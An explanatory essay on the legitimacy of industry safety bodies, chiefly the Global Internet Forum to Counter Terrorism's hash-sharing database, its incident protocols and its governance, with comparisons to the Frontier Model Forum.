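# The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, the Frontier Model Forum and the Legitimacy of Industry Safety Bodies

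## What would make an industry safety body legitimate?

An industry safety body is an organisation that competing companies set up and pay for to reduce a harm connected with their products. Outsiders have reason to want such a body because the companies usually know more about the harm than anyone else, but also to distrust it because the companies stand to lose the most from strict rules.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) on 26 June 2017 to deal with terrorist material on the internet. Each company posted the joint announcement on its own site (Microsoft, 2017). They said they would commission research, share what they knew with smaller companies with help from the United Nations, and improve the technical tools they already shared, chiefly a database of hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, which lets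 another company recognise the file without receiving it. GIFCT later became a separate non-profit, but companies still govern it. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, its Operating Board consists of Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft, YouTube and up to two other companies that the members elect each year. An Independent Advisory Committee of civil-society, government and intergovernmental members advises the board.

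The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the nearest equivalent in artificial intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023 to work on the safety of "frontier" models, the most capable AI models of the day. According to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the research organisation GovAI, the founders' aims included independent, standardised evaluations of models' capabilities and safety, and agreement on best practices for developing and releasing them. In September 2026, news reports described a further plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards authority.

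### Why rivals set up safety bodies

Some harms spread across platforms, and no company can prevent them alone. If YouTube removes a propaganda video, the same file can turn up on Facebook within the hour. Internet companies announced the shared hash database in December 2016 at the EU Internet Forum, where officials and companies meet. *Fighting Terrorism Online*, an account of the EU's work in this area, describes the database's purpose as stopping content from reappearing on other platforms. Companies can tell rivals which files to look for without losing customers.

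AI developers share some threats of this kind. In 2023 seven of them made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The text, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, lists subjects on which they should exchange information. One is attempts to get around a model's safeguards, where the adversary is an outsider, as it is for social media companies. Another is dangerous capabilities, which belong to the developer's own product. Developers have less incentive to share information about these because it reveals something unflattering about them to competitors and perhaps regulators.

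Governments also pushed the companies to act. Amber Rudd, then the British Home Secretary, said in the Home Office's *Breaking news* (2017) post on GIFCT's launch that she had brought the companies together in March and urged them to take the lead. On 22 June, after attacks in Britain, France and Belgium, EU leaders told internet companies to do their utmost against extremist material or face possible legislation, according to the news report *EU leaders urge Internet giants to fight online extremism* (2017). In the European Council's *Conclusions* (2017) from that summit, the leaders said they expected industry "to establish an Industry Forum" and to develop better tools for detecting and removing content automatically, and that they would add legislation "if necessary". Three days after the summit closed on 23 June, the four companies launched their forum and listed the summit's conclusions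 among the things it built on.

This does not prove that the companies founded GIFCT to keep a law away. They did not mention legislation in their announcement, and the hash database was already six months old. Still, companies that expect a law have an obvious interest in showing that it is unnecessary, and EU leaders had more or less offered to hold off if companies acted on their own. At most, GIFCT delayed legislation, since in 2021 the EU adopted a regulation that requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an order from a national authority.

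The FMF also followed a commitment to government. In 2023, the seven AI companies promised the White House, among other things, that they would "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards. Four of them launched the FMF five days after the White House announcement. GovAI pointed out that the other three, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, were missing from it.

Competition law limits what industry safety bodies can do. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition, though both allow some agreements whose benefits outweigh the restriction. Rivals who share hashes, research or test methods face fairly little legal risk. The risk is much larger, whatever their motive, if they agree not to release a certain kind of model before a certain date, or if large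 firms write a technical standard that only large firms can afford to meet. This probably helps to explain why GIFCT's founders offered tools, research and workshops but no common rule on what members must take down. A weak industry body is therefore not always a sign of bad faith, since rivals who want to bind one another may need the backing of a public authority.

### Acceptance, and good reason to accept

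Rudd welcomed GIFCT on its first day, as did Jean-Paul Laborde, head of the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED, 2017). The forum had not yet done anything, but its founders had won acceptance, which is one of the two things people mean by legitimacy.

Sociologists of organisations mostly study legitimacy in this sense. In *Managing Legitimacy*, a review of that research, Suchman (1995) treated it as a general perception that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of its society. He distinguished three types by their grounds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on people understanding the organisation or taking it for granted. CTED's welcome was at least partly pragmatic. The founders had made CTED a partner in the forum's knowledge-sharing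 network, and Laborde praised the forum for elevating a partnership that his office already had with the companies. Suchman also discussed strategies for gaining, maintaining and repairing legitimacy, which show the weakness of acceptance as a measure, since a competent press office can produce some of it.

In the other sense, legitimacy is a standard. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) called an institution legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. By ruling they meant making rules and attaching advantages or disadvantages to compliance. Stephens (2025), in *Legitimacy in the Literature*, drew a related line within management research, between an organisation that its stakeholders perceive as meeting their expectations and one that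 does meet them. A body that hides its mistakes well can be perceived as meeting expectations when it does not. In what follows, legitimacy means the standard, so a body is legitimate if others have good reason to accept its decisions.

Buchanan and Keohane proposed three criteria for legitimacy, and held that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them.

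- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it provides something that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better at a tolerable cost of switching.
- Institutional integrity: no gross gap separates its conduct from its declared procedures and goals. Their example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the most damning charge was that UN bodies had ignored the organisation's own accountability procedures.

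They deliberately make legitimacy a lower standard than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and if everyone held out for an ideal institution, there would be none to support. Calling a body legitimate but flawed means that critics should try to reform it before they try to abolish it.

Comparative benefit is an awkward criterion for industry bodies because the result depends on what the body is compared with. If companies set up a body partly to make a law unnecessary, it should be compared with that law as well as with having no body at all. Defenders tend to make only the latter comparison, which usually favors the body.

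Outsiders also have trouble finding out whether a body meets any of the three criteria, because insiders hold most of the information. Buchanan and Keohane treated persistent secrecy as evidence in itself, just as a buyer can reasonably conclude that a used car is bad if the seller won't let a mechanic examine it. So a legitimate institution must let outsiders see enough to judge it, and the people who check its claims must have interests that do not coincide too closely with its own. They made this a strong presumption but allowed for exceptions, which matters for a counter-terrorism body. Such a body has a fair argument against publishing the exact material its members look for, since propagandists could use the list to test what gets through.

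Their theory needs adjusting before it can be applied to GIFCT or the FMF. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which depend on the consent of states and issue rules to them. A company-run forum can reply that it rules nobody, because its members join freely and keep their own policies. That is a reasonable answer to the members, but a much weaker one to a user whose video disappears from several platforms because they matched it against the same hash, or to people whose exposure to a risky AI model depends on what a few developers regard as good practice. Buchanan and Keohane also took the continuing consent of democratic states as a presumptive requirement, and nothing in an industry body quite corresponds to it, since a minister's praise at the launch falls well short of consent.

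### Input, process and output

Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source, which helps show where a body is weak. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, drew on Abraham Lincoln's phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people". Decisions have input legitimacy (government by the people) when they express the preferences of those they bind. They have output legitimacy (government for the people) when they serve the common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, or more plainly process legitimacy, which concerns what happens between input and output. It depends on how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the decision-making is.

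When a block of flats has a broken lift, the households' vote on whether to replace it is the input. The process is the residents' committee showing everyone the quotes, explaining its choice and hearing objections. The output is a working lift at a price people can afford.

Good results can partly make up for limited participation, while Scharpf noted that seeking the widest possible consent may block any effective solution. Careful procedure cannot make up for poor results, but well-founded suspicion of favouritism, such as a contract going to the chairman's brother, will undermine confidence in both the vote and its results.

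The public did not elect the boards of industry bodies, so these bodies have to rely on output for their legitimacy. Their natural defence is that they achieve things that no single company or government could. This defence often leaves out a second requirement in Scharpf's account of output, which is arrangements to ensure that those in office use their powers for the common interest, and not for themselves and their clients. For states, he listed constitutional rights, independent courts, public debate and elections. An industry body has none of these by default, so its founders would have to build some substitute.

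Legitimacy also depends on who counts as "the people". Scharpf worried about decisions that affect people outside the group that made them, as when the German central bank set interest rates that could put people out of work in France. The gap between those who decide and those affected is probably wider in industry bodies, where the members vote but the decisions affect users, people whom terrorists target, and people who have never opened an account with any of the companies.

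### Accountability

Accountability is one part of process legitimacy, but the term is often used loosely. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

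The treasurer of the block of flats is accountable in this sense. She must present the accounts at the annual meeting, where residents can ask why the lift cost twice the estimate, and they can vote her out. If she only pins the accounts to the noticeboard, she is being transparent, but no one has to read them and she doesn't have to answer questions. If she asks residents beforehand what sort of lift they would like, she is consulting them. Bovens distinguished both transparency and consultation from accountability, which looks back at what the actor has already done. By the same reasoning, an advisory board that comments on next year's plans gives a body useful input, but it becomes an accountability forum only when it can also question last year's conduct and its verdict may have consequences.

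For Bovens, accountability requires possible consequences, but these can be as informal as bad publicity, and someone other than those receiving the explanation may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no formal power to punish and still obtains redress. The obligation to explain may also be self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. A voluntary industry body can therefore be accountable in the full sense, but only if it faces possible consequences as well as publishing reports, even if no one ever imposes them.

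A body can be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane described the World Bank as highly accountable, but chiefly to its biggest donor countries. This accountability did little for the people affected by the Bank's decisions. An industry body whose staff report faithfully to a board of member companies is in much the same position.

### Five questions

Readers can apply these ideas to GIFCT, the FMF and any authority that AI developers may add to them by looking up the answers to five questions.

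1. Who decides? This concerns votes: which people hold them, who put those people there, and whether anyone without a stake in the companies is among them.
2. Who outside the companies is heard? Advice from outsiders adds something even when they have no vote, but it matters who picks the advisers and whether the board has to reply.
3. Who can check? Someone independent needs enough access to test the body's claims, as the mechanic does with the used car.
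4. What follows from a failure? The consequence could be expulsion of a member, the loss of an office, a regulator's intervention or public embarrassment. It could also be nothing.
5. What has the body achieved? The fair comparison is with the feasible alternatives, legislation included, and results that only the members have measured deserve less weight.

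## How does GIFCT's shared database of terrorist content work?

The database holds hashes and descriptive labels, but not the members' pictures or videos. Each company computes hashes on its own systems and uploads them without any data about its users.

### From one platform to another

Suppose a moderator at a video-sharing site finds a clip in which a masked man praises a bombing under the logo of the Islamic State (ISIS). According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the clip's hash reaches other companies like this:

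1. The company decides that the clip is terrorist content and checks that it fits the taxonomy, which is GIFCT's set of criteria for what belongs in the database.
2. Its software computes a hash from the file.
3. The company adds the hash to the database, with labels that describe the content.
4. When a user posts a file on another member's platform, that platform hashes the file and checks the result against the database.
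5. If the hashes match, the second company flags the file for a human reviewer, who can confirm the match and apply that company's own rules.

Adding a hash therefore does not remove the content from other companies' platforms. GIFCT says on its page about the database that it does not dictate how members use hashes or enforce their rules. One company may delete the clip while another leaves it up because a news organisation posted it.

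In practice, a company's freedom to decide depends on its reviewers. GIFCT (2021) interviewed all its members and found that most had small review teams and very few linguists with the right dialects. A moderator who cannot understand the Arabic in a clip will probably rely on the label that a larger company attached to it. The larger company's judgement then has more influence than GIFCT's description suggests.

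Members can record whether they agree with a hash's labels and with its inclusion in the database. At the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes had any such feedback, nearly all of it favourable. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because members choose which hashes to comment on and the other 98% depend on the judgement of whoever uploaded them.

Members can also withdraw a hash, for instance because another member objected to it or because extremists now use the image differently. Some withdraw hashes because they no longer have the original file, which privacy laws require them to delete after a time. Without the file, they can't check the image to settle a dispute about the hash.

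### Exact and perceptual hashes

The database accepts two types of hash. One is the exact, or cryptographic, hash, which identifies one particular file and is commonly computed with MD5 or SHA-256. Exact hashes are quick to compute and compare, and they almost never confuse one file with another. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so anyone can avoid a match by saving the video again at a lower quality.

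A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like, so similar pictures have similar hashes. The main method for images in GIFCT's database is PDQ, which Facebook developed and released as open-source software. PDQ first converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to a standard size, which discards colour and fine detail. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the small picture as a mixture of broad and fine patterns of light and dark. The result is a 256-bit hash. PDQ also scores how much detail the picture has. A featureless picture scores zero, which means the platform should not rely on its hash, because blank pictures look much alike.

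A related method, TMK, extends PDQ to video, and members can also use Microsoft's PhotoDNA. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, by GIFCT's then director of technology (Thorley, 2023), explains that GIFCT hashes the text of PDFs so that software can find documents with similar wording. Audio was still a gap, and GIFCT planned for a group of members to look at it in 2026.

GIFCT usually says that nobody can turn a hash back into the picture it came from. Thorley wrote only that nobody could do so easily, and noted signs that AI systems could reverse some hashing methods. If they can, a leaked copy of the database could reveal information about the original pictures.

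### A worked example

To compare two perceptual hashes, software counts the positions at which they differ. Engineers call this number the Hamming distance. Here are the first 16 bits of two hashes:

1011 0010 0111 0100

1011 0110 0111 0101

They differ at the sixth and sixteenth positions, so the distance over this stretch is 2. Suppose the distance over all 256 bits is 12, and the platform treats any distance up to 31 as a match. The numbers in the table below are also assumptions. The stored hash comes from a still of the masked man standing at a lectern in front of a black flag.

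| Upload | Distance from stored hash | Match at a threshold of 31? | Match at a threshold of 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same still, saved at lower quality | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| The same still, cropped and with subtitles | 47 | No | Yes |
| A headteacher at a lectern in front of a black curtain | 55 | No | Yes |
| A beach at sunset | 126 | No | No |

With the looser threshold, the platform finds the cropped copy but also flags the headteacher. Engineers measure this trade-off with recall, the share of real copies that the system finds, and precision, the share of its matches that are right. Loosening the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

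If the bits were random and independent, two unrelated pictures would differ at about 128 positions and almost never at as few as 60. But many portraits, title cards and news studios look alike once software has shrunk them and removed the colour, so wrong matches probably involve a few common layouts.

A stricter threshold cannot prevent every mistake. If a broadcaster shows the masked man in a report on the bombing, the hashes may match perfectly even though the upload is journalism. In 2021, GIFCT's staff gave the similar example of a terrorist group's logo in a professor's slides. The hash doesn't record who posted a picture or why, so a reviewer has to work that out from the context.

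### Why a tiny error rate still matters

GIFCT's staff have described terrorism as a low-prevalence, high-risk problem, and the low prevalence makes wrong matches more important than their rate suggests. Suppose that users upload a billion images in a day. The other figures here are also assumptions, which I've chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- One upload in 100,000 is a copy of something in the database, which makes 10,000 copies.
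- The system finds 95% of those copies, or 9,500.
- It wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other uploads, or about 100,000.

Reviewers then receive about 109,500 matches. Fewer than one in eleven is correct, even though the system handles 99.99% of innocent uploads correctly. If each match takes 30 seconds to review, the incorrect ones alone would take about a hundred people working eight-hour days.

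If the error rate falls to one in a million, only 1,000 matches are wrong, and about nine in ten are right. If the platform then loosens its threshold, it might find 99% of copies but wrongly flag one innocent upload in 100,000. It would find 400 more copies but also make 9,000 more mistakes, and only about half of its matches would be right.

The results also depend on the platform. On a site where only one upload in ten million is a copy, the strict setting would produce 95 correct matches and 1,000 false ones. Software that works well on a forum popular with extremists may therefore do badly on a site for family photographs.

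A member that removed every match automatically would also remove content matched by mistake, which is a strong argument for human review. GIFCT includes review in its description of the process but leaves members free to use matches as they like.

### What members may add

The founding companies had no agreed definition of terrorism, so they started with a narrow rule. A member could add an image or video only if it had removed the item as terrorist content and the producer was on the UN Security Council's Consolidated Sanctions List. Nearly all the hashes related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, ISIS and other groups that the UN had designated. In its latest report, GIFCT says it started with the Council's narrower "1267" list, which covers al-Qaeda and ISIS. Its earlier documents and its database page name the consolidated list, which is more consistent with the Taliban hashes.

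On 15 March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He was not on the UN list, so GIFCT made an exception and created a separate "crisis bank" for hashes of his material. It then adopted a general rule that members could add content an attacker or accomplice had produced if GIFCT formally activated its protocol for such attacks.

This still left out a good deal of far-right material. The manifestos of the men who attacked Oslo in 2011, Christchurch in 2019 and El Paso, Texas, later the same year did not qualify, because the attackers were not on the UN list and the database did not accept PDFs. The El Paso attacker had cited the Christchurch manifesto as an inspiration. GNET (2021), the academic research network that GIFCT funds, published a criticism that relying on the UN list largely neglected the violent extremism that GIFCT's mission covers.

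GIFCT could have widened the taxonomy by adding more government lists, which let everyone see which groups are covered. But members feared pressure from undemocratic governments, some of which have put journalists and opposition parties on their terrorist lists. Members also noted that existing lists concentrated on Islamist groups. The alternative was to include content based on what it shows or urges people to do. This approach can cover attackers who belong to no organisation, but the eligible content is harder to define. For example, instructions for making explosives also appear in forums about hunting and fireworks.

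GIFCT combined the two approaches. In 2021 it announced three additions: attackers' manifestos in PDF form, publications with a terrorist organisation's branding, and hashes of web addresses where Tech Against Terrorism, a partner organisation, had found terrorist content. Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), a hash must qualify by one of three routes:

- The producer is a terrorist entity on the UN list.
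- An attacker or accomplice produced the content, and the attack led GIFCT to activate one of the incident procedures that allow hash-sharing.
- The content passes a set of behavioural tests.

Content must pass four behavioural tests. The producer must not be a government body. The content must carry a recognisable sign of an organisation or ideology, such as a logo or slogan. Hatred of people for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, must be central to the producer's ideology. The content itself must call for violence by civilians or vigilantes.

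These tests exclude a lot of material. An army's film of its own atrocities fails the first, and an anonymous threat without any symbol fails the second. Material from a group that celebrates killing for its own sake, without hating any protected group, appears to fail the third, though it could still enter the database by another route, for instance if a member of the group filmed an attack.

GIFCT has since reviewed the criteria with START, a research consortium on terrorism. GIFCT planned to carry out the resulting recommendations during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

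### What the database contains

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDFs. GIFCT counts files as one item if they look identical or nearly identical to the human eye. Each item has about six hashes on average, partly because people alter and repost the same material.

The number of hashes grew by about 123,500 in 2025, but GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* (2025) had already reported 408,000 distinct items. Most of the new hashes were therefore probably variants of items already in the database, although withdrawals may have offset the addition of some new items.

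About 92% of the hashes have a behaviour label. The table gives each label's share of these hashes, with the definitions GIFCT published in 2021.

| Behaviour | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | Praising, condoning or celebrating an attack afterwards | 75.6% |
| Graphic violence | Murder, torture, rape or serious injury of defenceless people | 16.0% |
| Recruitment and instruction | Seeking followers or giving them operational guidance | 6.3% |
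| Imminent credible threat | A specific public threat against civilians or civilian infrastructure | 2.1% |

The largest category also requires a lot of judgement. A reviewer can usually recognise footage of an execution, but may struggle to tell whether a speaker is condoning an attack or explaining it. Critics have objected to how little outsiders can see of these decisions and to the database's bias towards Islamist material.

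Not every member uses the database. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, and only those that have completed an information-sharing agreement have access. GIFCT names 23 members that have connected to the database or are in the process of connecting. Some of these, such as Meta's Facebook and Instagram, belong to the same company. None of the seven platforms that joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok and Snap, is among the 23. X, formerly Twitter and one of GIFCT's founders, left that year. Services with end-to-end encryption gain little from image hashes because they cannot see what their users send.

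### When an attacker films the attack

A database of known content is of little use in the first minutes of a livestreamed attack, because nobody has hashed the footage yet. GIFCT developed the Content Incident Protocol in April 2019 to get the hashes to its members quickly. According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, all four of these conditions had to hold:

- A terrorist, violent extremist or mass-violence attack had taken place offline.
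- The attacker or an accomplice had livestreamed or recorded it.
- The video showed murder or attempted murder.
- The video was on members' platforms, or was spreading so widely that it seemed certain to reach them.

The companies on GIFCT's Operating Board formally decided whether an attack met the conditions for activating the protocol. Members could then share hashes of the attacker's video and related content, while GIFCT informed its members and the relevant governments. The protocol ended when members could confirm that the volume of content and its potential impact had noticeably fallen.

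GIFCT used the protocol on 14 May 2022, when a gunman livestreamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The shooting began at 2:30 pm local time, according to *Agnostic About Extremism*, a report by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and extremism. The streaming service Twitch cut off the livestream within two minutes of the start of the violence.

GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 pm, nearly two and a half hours after the attack began. GIFCT (2022) said at the time that its members were already in contact by then. GIFCT opened the database to hashes of the video, still images from it and content featuring the attacker's manifesto, and alerted the US government and its own Independent Advisory Committee. It ended the protocol at 6:31 pm on Sunday, although members could still add hashes.

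In that time members added about 870 distinct items (740 images and 130 videos). By the end of 2025 the database held 46,280 hashes with the Buffalo label. That total includes altered copies and later additions, so it is not a count of different scenes.

Comparisons with earlier attacks are rough because the reported times start from different points. The NZ Herald reported that in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, about five hours passed between the first contact among members and activation, which excludes any time between the start of the attack and that contact. In Glendale, Arizona, in 2020, GIFCT activated the protocol about 90 minutes after the first shots. Activation took longer in Buffalo than in Glendale, so GIFCT was not simply getting faster with practice.

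Observers disagreed about whether the response worked. Paul Ash, a New Zealand official who worked on the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies after the mosque attacks, told RNZ (2022) that the Buffalo video had not gone viral the way the Christchurch video had, partly because of GIFCT's quick activation. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who advises the campaign group Counter Extremism Project, said in its *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* that companies had largely failed to stop people from reposting the video, and that millions had already watched and shared it.

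Both men may be right, since a video can spread less than the Christchurch one did and still reach millions of people. GIFCT's figures cannot settle the matter. Its debrief, *Incident Response* (2022), acknowledged that the count of distinct items did not show how often people had uploaded or viewed the footage.

The debrief also identified two gaps. The year before, GIFCT had announced hashes for web addresses and PDFs, but neither was ready. If someone put the video on a site outside GIFCT and posted a link on a member's platform, the member had no file to match. Members could hash images of the manifesto but not the PDF itself.

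In September 2025, GIFCT replaced the Content Incident Protocol and its two lower alert levels with three new procedures (GIFCT, 2025). A Perpetrator Content Incident covers material that the attacker produced, and only this procedure allows members to share hashes of such material. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who had a significant online presence but did not produce media as part of the attack. An Incident Advisory covers events with unclear facts or no obvious end.

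The Operating Board still decides on Perpetrator Content Incidents, with the executive director involved "as needed". Discord and Twitch hold the board's two elected seats for 2026. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 20 activations of the new procedures between January and September 2026, compared with 14 activations of all kinds in 2025. Seven of the 20 were Perpetrator Content Incidents.

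## Why did GIFCT become an independent organisation?

GIFCT began as a consortium of companies with no legal existence of its own. The companies turned it into a non-profit after the Christchurch attack. By then governments wanted a permanent body to deal with, and the forum probably had more to do than employees of rival firms could manage alongside their other work. The companies gave the new body a director, staff and a committee of outside advisers, but kept the board seats for themselves.

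### From shared hashes to a separate body

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the hash database on 5 December 2016 (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*). In their joint statement, which appears in Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, they promised to start with the "most extreme and egregious" images and videos, which were likely to break all four companies' rules. Each company would keep its own rules and handle its own users' appeals. They hardly needed an organisation for this, and Facebook hosted the database.

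The forum they launched in June 2017 had wider aims. In the joint announcement on Microsoft's site, the companies said they would define standard ways of reporting removals and hold workshops around the world. They did not mention an office, a budget or employees. They took turns chairing the forum. Google was chair for a time, Facebook held the position in 2019 and Microsoft took over in 2020.

The Christchurch gunman murdered 51 people on 15 March 2019. Facebook carried his livestream and, according to CNN (2019), did nothing about it until the police alerted the company. On 15 May, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and technology companies together in Paris to adopt the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments on terrorist and violent extremist content. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre counted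 17 governments and eight companies among the Call's first supporters, listing Google and its subsidiary YouTube separately.

In the Christchurch Call, the companies promised to prevent uploads of terrorist and violent extremist content, reduce the risks of livestreaming and publish regular figures on what they removed. They also promised to coordinate their work, "for instance by investing in and expanding the GIFCT". The Call gives GIFCT only as an example of how they might cooperate and does not mention a separate organisation. Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content* lists the nine steps that Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter published in response, and these do not mention one either. Four of the steps were joint, including a protocol for sharing information during an attack.

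The companies announced the new body on 23 September 2019, at a meeting on the Call during the UN General Assembly. GIFCT (2019) said it would become "an independent organization led by an Executive Director", with its own technology, counter-terrorism and operations teams. By 20 December, *Our Work Continues* (GIFCT, 2019) described the organisation as established, and GIFCT was looking for a director. On 23 June 2020, GIFCT (2020) named Nicholas Rasmussen, a former director of the US National Counterterrorism Center, as its first full-time executive director, and he started on 29 June.

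### Who wanted the change?

Governments had been pressing the companies since before GIFCT existed, as the British and EU statements of 2017 show. After Christchurch, New Zealand and France had a more specific interest, because they had sponsored the Christchurch Call and needed somebody to carry it out. WITNESS (2019), a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, reported that New Zealand's government expected the reformed GIFCT to be independent and to lead much of the industry's work under the Call. Ardern told the New York meeting that she wanted something like civil defence, ready for an attack as emergency services are ready for fires and floods. A forum with no permanent staff would have struggled to provide that.

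Governments were also involved in the planning. When the companies announced the new body, they already had eight official bodies as members of its advisory committee: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, the European Commission and CTED, the UN counter-terrorism office that had welcomed GIFCT's launch in 2017. GIFCT said that advocacy groups and human rights specialists would join later. The United States agreed to join the committee even though it had declined to sign the Christchurch Call, whose overall goals it supported.

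Governments did not necessarily want to run GIFCT. Ardern was content, at least in public, for the companies to keep control. In IBC's *Extreme content watchdog will become an independent organisation*, which drew on a Reuters report, she described a board of company representatives with a separate advisory committee.

The companies also had practical reasons to make GIFCT independent. During 2019 it grew to nine member companies, held four workshops and supported 13 research papers. It also assessed more than 35 attacks and other events to decide whether to activate the Content Incident Protocol, its emergency procedure for footage filmed by attackers. GIFCT had no full-time director until 2020, so employees of the member companies presumably did much of this work on top of their ordinary jobs. GIFCT probably also lost some knowledge and contacts each time the chair passed from one company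 to the next. A separate organisation can employ people, sign contracts and collect contributions from more members. GIFCT gave a similar reason, saying the change would bring "greater resources and capacity".

Facebook may have had another motive. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, was GIFCT's chair and presented the plan in New York, six months after the livestream had brought the company heavy criticism. Facebook was surely more comfortable with the industry's response coming from a new body than from itself. This is a guess, as none of the companies gave it as a reason.

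Civil society groups had asked for more openness, but not for this organisation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that attended the New York meeting, reported that company representatives had promised GIFCT would be far more inclusive of civil society. EFF was unsure "just how independent it will be", because an industry-led board would still govern it and social media companies would still provide most of the money.

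Other groups were blunter. In February 2020, Human Rights Watch (2020), Amnesty International, EFF and 15 other organisations told the four founding companies in a letter that they would not apply for seats on the new committee. They complained that governments had negotiated directly over GIFCT's future while civil society was "a barely consulted afterthought". They wanted an independent assessment of GIFCT's human rights risks, an outside audit of the content behind the hashes and more public information. They also worried about the non-profit status, and asked for an analysis of whether any law could compel the new body to disclose user data. That risk is smaller while members upload hashes without information about users, but it would grow if GIFCT began to hold more data.

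The interim director replied privately on 3 April. The groups were not satisfied, and 16 organisations wrote to Rasmussen in July to repeat their concerns. He had more success with them over a human rights assessment, which GIFCT commissioned. Rasmussen replied to it publicly in *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (2021), after a six-month "listening tour" of industry, governments, academics and civil society.

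On this evidence, the attack and the Christchurch Call best explain why the change came in 2019, and the companies' need for staff helps explain why they chose a permanent organisation. Civil society had the least influence. Its criticism probably encouraged the companies to offer outsiders a formal role, but many of the critics refused that role.

### What the companies set up

GIFCT said in December 2019 that it was "an independent 501c3 based in the US". Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charities and similar bodies from income tax if they serve a public purpose and their earnings do not enrich insiders. The founding companies, which are rivals, could instead have formed a trade association, which may openly serve its members' business interests. Charitable status limits what GIFCT may do with its money, but the founders can still fill the board with their own employees.

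The tax records do not quite match GIFCT's account. GIFCT announced its status in December 2019, but 501c3 Lookup, a website that republishes official data, dates the ruling on its tax exemption to October 2021. Cause IQ, a similar site, gives 2021 as the year GIFCT was formed. The founders probably incorporated GIFCT first and the tax authority approved its exemption later, as is common. An exemption usually covers the period back to incorporation if the organisation applies within 27 months, so GIFCT's account was probably not wrong in any important way. In December 2019, however, GIFCT seems to have been incorporated and expecting an exemption that the tax authority had not yet recognised.

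According to Cause IQ, GIFCT files Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations. A US charity counts as a private foundation unless it can show otherwise, for instance by proving broad financial support from the public. GIFCT would struggle to prove this because technology companies fund it. The classification helps outsiders because private foundations must name their major donors in their public returns, while most other charities can withhold the names.

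GIFCT (2022) said that its four founding companies had funded it from the start and that other members began to contribute in 2021. Members now pay annual dues according to their tier. Grantable's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism Inc*, which compiles figures from the tax returns, shows a small organisation that has been spending more than it receives:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Total assets |
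|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.77 million | $4.10 million | $6.08 million |
| 2023 | $3.27 million | $4.20 million | $5.12 million |
| 2024 | $3.21 million | $3.31 million | $4.88 million |

The shortfalls add up to about $1.4 million over three years, though GIFCT nearly broke even in 2024. Its assets at the end of that year would have covered roughly 18 months of spending.

The Operating Board is GIFCT's highest governing body. In the 2019 plan, GIFCT said that governance would "reside with the industry-led Operating Board", and the founding companies took the seats. In 2024 the board made up to two more seats available to other members, but it has never given a vote to anyone outside the member companies. Lucido Data's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism Inc* lists five officers from GIFCT's 2024 tax return: an executive director paid $276,000 and four unpaid people, who are probably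 company representatives.

The executive director runs the staff and the programmes. GIFCT called the post "independent" but also made the director responsible for fundraising, so the director must ask for money from the companies the post is supposed to be independent of.

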